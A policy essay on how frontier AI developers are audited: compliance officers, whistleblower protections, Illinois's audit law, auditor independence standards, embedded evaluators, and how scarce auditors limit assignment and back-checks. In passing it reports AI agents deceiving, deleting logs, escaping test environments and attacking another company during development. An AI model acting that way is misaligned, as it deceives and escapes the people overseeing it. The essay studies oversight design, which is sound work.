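Outside evaluators see a model for days or weeks, whereas compliance officers work at the developer all year and help decide what counts as following the law there. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar process in employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left much unclear about how to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman and colleagues later analysed about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

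AI developers could influence the law in the same way, and more quickly. California already requires the largest ones to write their own safety frameworks, and New York will from January 1, 2027. If most of them adopt similar committees, tests and sign-off procedures, a court may treat these as what a reasonable developer does, even if nobody has shown that they prevent harm. Edelman's research shows that the existence of the employers' offices was poor evidence that they worked, though it does not show that they were useless.

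Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande also interviewed employees who handled discrimination complaints, and found that they tended to recast the complaints as poor management or personality clashes. They often settled the dispute without addressing the legal question. A compliance officer could likewise treat an AI agent's deception as a software bug, which engineers would fix without anyone reporting it to California's Office of Emergency Services.

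Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey give a more favourable account of internal staff, based on fieldwork in the laboratories of an American research university. Safety staff there knew that scientists would never follow every rule all the time. Those who kept practice close to the rules spent time in the laboratories, asked open questions and worked out practical adjustments with the scientists. They treated the gap between rules and practice as something to manage every day. A system that relied only on paperwork would have hidden that gap.

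A compliance officer at an AI developer who sat with the engineers running the agents would hear about a deleted log long before it appeared in a formal report. But Piore's research suggests that the officer would also start to care about those engineers' approval. Whether this closeness improves compliance probably depends on whether the officer can delay a release without permission from the people who want to ship it.

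Boeing's experience shows what can happen when staff lack that protection. The US aviation regulator let some Boeing employees formally represent it in certifying the company's aircraft, and Boeing eventually certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The surveys measured how employees felt, not how many decisions the pressure changed.

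### What whistleblower laws cover

Contracts can discourage employees from speaking out even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then abandoned the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

California's SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share these reports with officers and directors each quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

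The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group than California's SB 53. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and it covers self-employed workers and contractors' staff as well as employees. A freelance red-teamer who reports a breach to the AI Office could therefore have protection in Europe that SB 53 would not provide. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, but it is less clear how well it would protect an evaluator from an independent non-profit, whose main fear may be losing access to the next model.

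Whistleblower laws help employees who believe their company has broken the rules, but they do little when staff sincerely see a reportable incident as a routine bug. The complaint handlers in Edelman's research similarly saw discrimination as a personality clash.

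## Designs proposed for auditing frontier developers

One argument for third-party audits of frontier developers is that an outside auditor who read the same logs might not accept that an agent's deception was a routine bug. Such audits are spreading fast. Illinois has made them compulsory from 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed up outside evaluators this autumn. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposed designs differ most in who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats the auditor's work.

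### A yearly audit that the developer arranges

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It copies much of the California and New York laws but, unlike them, requires a developer to retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

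Auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, according to *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, a note by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. LegiScan's legislative summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists what a large developer's framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks from models it uses only internally. Internal use matters because the agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 were not serving customers at the time. The Act also sets requirements for access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results.

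A developer that retains its auditor chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. An independence rule can exclude an auditor who owns shares in the developer or sells it other services, but an auditor with neither tie may still want next year's contract. Gujarat's limits on conflicts of interest did not prevent false reports, and SB 315 keeps the incentive that the Gujarat trial tried to remove.

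Auditing developers against their own frameworks also rewards vague commitments. If one developer promises at least 20 working days of outside testing before each release, another promises testing "appropriate to the risk", and both allow six days, an auditor has to report only the first for breaking its commitment. Auditors could reduce this distortion by listing commitments too vague to test alongside those the developer met or broke.

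Publishing the auditor's fee and hours along with the findings would be a simple safeguard. Low prices were an early sign that Gujarat's auditors weren't taking their measurements. If two people audited an entire frontier developer in a week, their report would deserve the same suspicion, however reassuring its conclusion.

### What different audits can establish

A developer could satisfy a duty to have an audit with a brief review of its documents or with months of testing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes:

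| Level | What the auditor does | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, trusts the company's statements less and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
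| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The first row means that even the best audits today depend on what the company chooses to show. The label would at least warn readers, but it wouldn't change the auditor's incentives, since an auditor with deep access can leave things out of a report as easily as one with shallow access.

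The proposal deals more directly with audits that go out of date. Auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if those conditions changed. For example, a developer that altered a model's safeguards after the tests could no longer cite the old result. A release or a serious incident would trigger a new review without waiting for the yearly one. Illinois could keep its audits annual and still get much of this benefit if auditors wrote expiry conditions into their reports.

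Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They name four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They divide the company into digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Pairing each risk with each part of the company gives twelve areas, and a team covering all of them in a few weeks will probably spend most of its time on documents, as Lipsky's theory predicts. American nursing-home inspectors with a thousand rules to enforce used only a fraction of them. The proposal allows a single audit to cover only some areas, provided other audits cover the rest, and the inspection evidence favours this approach.

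The proposal recommends automating audit procedures wherever feasible. This involves a similar trade-off, because automation carries the same risk of shared errors as a standard test suite. The proposal would also let auditors define their own measures and pass marks instead of accepting the developer's. That would limit shared errors only if auditors use this freedom, and an overworked auditor may well reuse the previous auditor's tests.

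### Paying the auditors and checking their work

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

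The payment clause would probably have permitted Gujarat's old system. Auditors there could expect to lose a client after an unfavorable report, so plants didn't need contracts that paid more for a favorable one. The 72-hour duty is more useful because the finding would go to the government as well as the client. But evaluators would have to judge whether a risk was "imminent", and those who wanted to keep a contract would have a reason to decide that it wasn't.

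Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This is closer to the Gujarat trial, which paid auditors from a central pool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. In Gujarat, however, researchers with no stake in the plants ran the pool and assigned the auditors. If developers controlled the fund together, no single company could punish an auditor for a harsh report, but the industry could still favour auditors it found easy to work with. An independent board could instead hold the money and assign the auditors.

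Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard contracts that make it harder for a developer to shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between developers and audit firms. Research on revolving doors supports restricting moves to developers more strongly than moves from them. Patent examiners favoured firms that later hired them, whereas the past careers of Australian nursing-home inspectors explained little about how strictly they enforced the standards. A long ban on former developer staff becoming auditors would also exclude many of the people who know where a developer's records are likely to be incomplete.

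The proposal would also accredit auditors, with different grades and specialist endorsements. England introduced something similar for building inspectors after Grenfell. Accreditation can keep unqualified people out, but it gives little indication of whether qualified ones will report what they find. In Gujarat, the threat of decertification did not keep auditors honest.

Brundage and colleagues want a body to check that AI auditors are honest, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American company accounts. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. PCAOB inspections seem to improve audits, although they mostly cover the auditor's files. An AI equivalent could also rerun some of the tests on a preserved copy of the model, which would expose invented or selective results that might go unnoticed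 in tidy files.

A different federal draft would give more of the work to the government's own evaluators at CAISI. The Institute for Law & AI describes a section under which CAISI would set up and administer a system of "independent verification organisations", private bodies that regularly assess developers' precautions. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, supporters prefer this to having CAISI run the tests itself because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and they expect private organisations to attract the money and talent needed to find out. That may be true, but England's private building inspectors also operated in a market, and one of the largest was unwilling to upset its customers. CAISI would therefore have to limit developers' choice of verifier as well as license the verifiers.

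Badly designed audits could leave the public worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that they could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Courts could contribute to this, as they did with the complaint procedures Edelman studied. A developer facing a lawsuit over SB 315 or SB 53 will presumably present its clean audit reports, and a judge who cannot tell an AAL-1 audit from an AAL-2 audit may give them too much weight.

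### What AEF-1 counts as independent

Evaluators have begun to set their own standards for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, produced AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages that lists minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent and includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

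The standard bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances. The checklist also asks whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that "simultaneously" leaves out people who have just quit the company, recently finished consulting for it or are discussing a job there. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about a period of years. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. The European Commission looks at an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

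This gap mattered in November 2026, when METR assessed Anthropic with a team that included someone in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR was not hiding the talks, but the standard did not cover them. Given the patent research, a possible future job is more worrying than a past one, and it would be easy to require an evaluator to leave the project when talks begin.

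Another gap is that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose shares held by a competitor of the developer it audits, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or that the investment has affected its work. But such a tie could make an evaluator too harsh on its investor's rival, and rules against capture would not cover that bias. Panels that write American heart treatment guidelines are stricter about such ties. A member with links to a company that makes a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but cannot vote on them.

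Disclosure forms cannot address some pressures, such as an evaluator's need for access to the next model. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further than the checklist. It asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and it says evaluators should not do other significant business with the developer. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Daniel Ho, who led the food inspection trial in King County.

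### Evaluators who work inside the company

The letter responded to a proposal for much closer access. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. The essay proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, to make such promises verifiable. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing both audits and embedded evaluators into law.

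Developers have started to act on the idea to different degrees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this kind of access and would publish its results. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

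Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited AI companies, said the auditors would get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights, and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become friends.

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedding, but the record of resident examiners supports Edwards and Chiodo at least in part, though it does not show how much leniency results from stationing examiners permanently at a bank. Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot remove them, whereas an evaluator embedded under a voluntary agreement works as closely with the company but lacks an examiner's authority.

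The best reply to the objection is that some dangers can't be seen from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. It also cannot show whether the company monitors all its internal agents or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. The point about timing is hard to dispute, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

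Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. This makes the problem harder, because auditors who spend months questioning engineers will get to know them. Regulators would do better to separate access from working on site. Evaluators can have the same permissions as senior staff, including the right to call any engineer, while keeping their desks, colleagues and social lives elsewhere. A few could work on site in rotation, since Huising and Silbey's research on laboratory safety staff suggests that some presence is worth its risks. A second group who had never met the developer's staff could review the findings.

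There is also disagreement over what a company may remove from an audit report before publication. Amodei would let Anthropic remove information that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose from the start, and Edwards expects the company's redactions to follow its political and commercial interests. The forum's letter would allow redaction only for a limited time and for listed reasons. A simpler check would be to have someone outside the company read both versions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could then see whether the missing passages contained trade secrets or unfavourable findings.

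The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and allow emergency action against a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could keep stronger laws, so Illinois's audits would continue. Hashim and colleagues report that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

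Government employment would remove two of the weaknesses of the voluntary version, because a developer could neither end the evaluator's contract nor withhold the next model as a punishment. Evaluators could still go to Friday drinks with the developer's staff and leave for a much better-paid job there. Government employment would also add the risk that managers weaken findings, as Beim found at the New York Fed, so an evaluator's original finding should stay on file, with the name of anyone who changed it and the reason. The new regulator would also need enough evaluators to avoid a queue like the one at England's building regulator.

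### Five developers and four auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants to which auditors and back-checks could be randomly assigned. Frontier AI has far fewer companies and auditors. In a hypothetical example, five developers each need two audits a year, and only four organisations are qualified to do them. Each auditor has a conflict of interest with three of the five developers, such as employing one developer's former staff or having a funder with shares in another.

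| Developer | Auditors without a conflict |
|---|---|
| A | W and X |
| B | X |
| C | Y and Z |
| D | Z |
| E | W and Y |

If there were no conflicts, a regulator could assign any of the four auditors to each of the five developers, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible allocations. With the conflicts in the table, there are only 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. Developers B and D know in advance which auditor they will get, while A, C and E each have an equal chance of getting either of two. A rule against auditing the same developer two years in a row would leave B and D with no auditor in the second year. A, C and E would have only one possible auditor each, so they would also know in advance which one they would get.

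The same shortage limits back-checks. Repeating a fifth of the ten audits gives two comparisons a year. If auditors soften one report in four and a repeat audit always detects it, a regulator would still see a clean record in 56 percent of years (0.75 × 0.75). A 95 percent chance of catching at least one softened report would require 11 repeats, which would take until the sixth year.

Those two repeat audits could still deter dishonesty, because an auditor who may be back-checked has a reason to be careful even if the regulator learns little from the result. But nobody without a conflict is available to repeat the audits of B and D, so the auditors of those two developers can be certain that they won't be back-checked.

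The real market already has some of these features. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could not easily check another evaluator's work at either company without reviewing a project near its own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders and staff among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such links are common in a small field and don't prove bias, but they weaken a back-check because two evaluators can both be independent of a developer but not of each other.

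One new auditor with no ties to anyone and enough staff to take on any of the five developers would raise the number of possible allocations from 8 to 108 and give B and D a second auditor each. A government team could fill this role. Accrediting more private auditors is riskier while developers can choose among them, as the vehicle-testing garages showed. A regulator should therefore take over the assignment of auditors before it tries to enlarge the market.

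### Twelve files and six auditors

A regulator could learn more about auditors' judgement by giving several of them the same cases. For example, six people from the audit organisations could each receive the same twelve case files, with the developers' names removed, and decide alone whether each developer broke a commitment. Their 72 judgements would allow 180 comparisons between two auditors (15 pairs on each of 12 files), compared with two a year from repeat audits. The comparisons would overlap heavily because they involve the same few people and files, so they would give less precise results than 180 separate cases.

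The results might look like this:

| Number of files | Auditors who find a breach | Pairs who agree on each file |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | All six | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | Three | 6 of 15 |
| 2 | One | 10 of 15 |

The pairs agree in 152 of 180 comparisons, or 84 percent. The four disputed files are more useful than that figure because they show which clauses auditors disagree about. If the auditors who find a breach in the evenly split files all come from the same two organisations, the organisations have probably developed different readings of the rule. If the splits follow no pattern, the disagreement more likely comes from the wording or the evidence. The group could then discuss those files, as King County's inspectors discussed their most confusing items.

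The designers should plant a known breach in some of the files to catch errors that every auditor makes. If two of the five files that all six auditors passed contained a planted breach, the auditors would share a blind spot, and their shared errors would have raised the 84 percent figure. The designers could also vary the tone of the developer's letters between copies. Three auditors would see each version of a file, enough for a first look at whether a cooperative tone leads to a milder decision.

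Illinois could commission such a test during 2027, before the first compulsory audits, because it requires no access to any developer. Using invented files would also avoid most disputes over trade secrets. Twelve files and six people would be too few for a precise estimate for the whole profession, but repeating the test each year with new files would show whether auditors' judgments were becoming less consistent with each other.

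The test would miss everything that happens before an auditor has a complete file. Auditors must work out what to request, notice when a log is missing and persuade a busy engineer to explain the gap. Hoban's worst omissions at Grenfell came at this stage, and he might have judged a well-prepared file correctly.

A test on anonymous files would also miss how auditors behave when they need to keep a client's goodwill. They would know they were being tested, and they would have more time than usual and no contract to lose. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A single test score for each firm would not have shown that difference.
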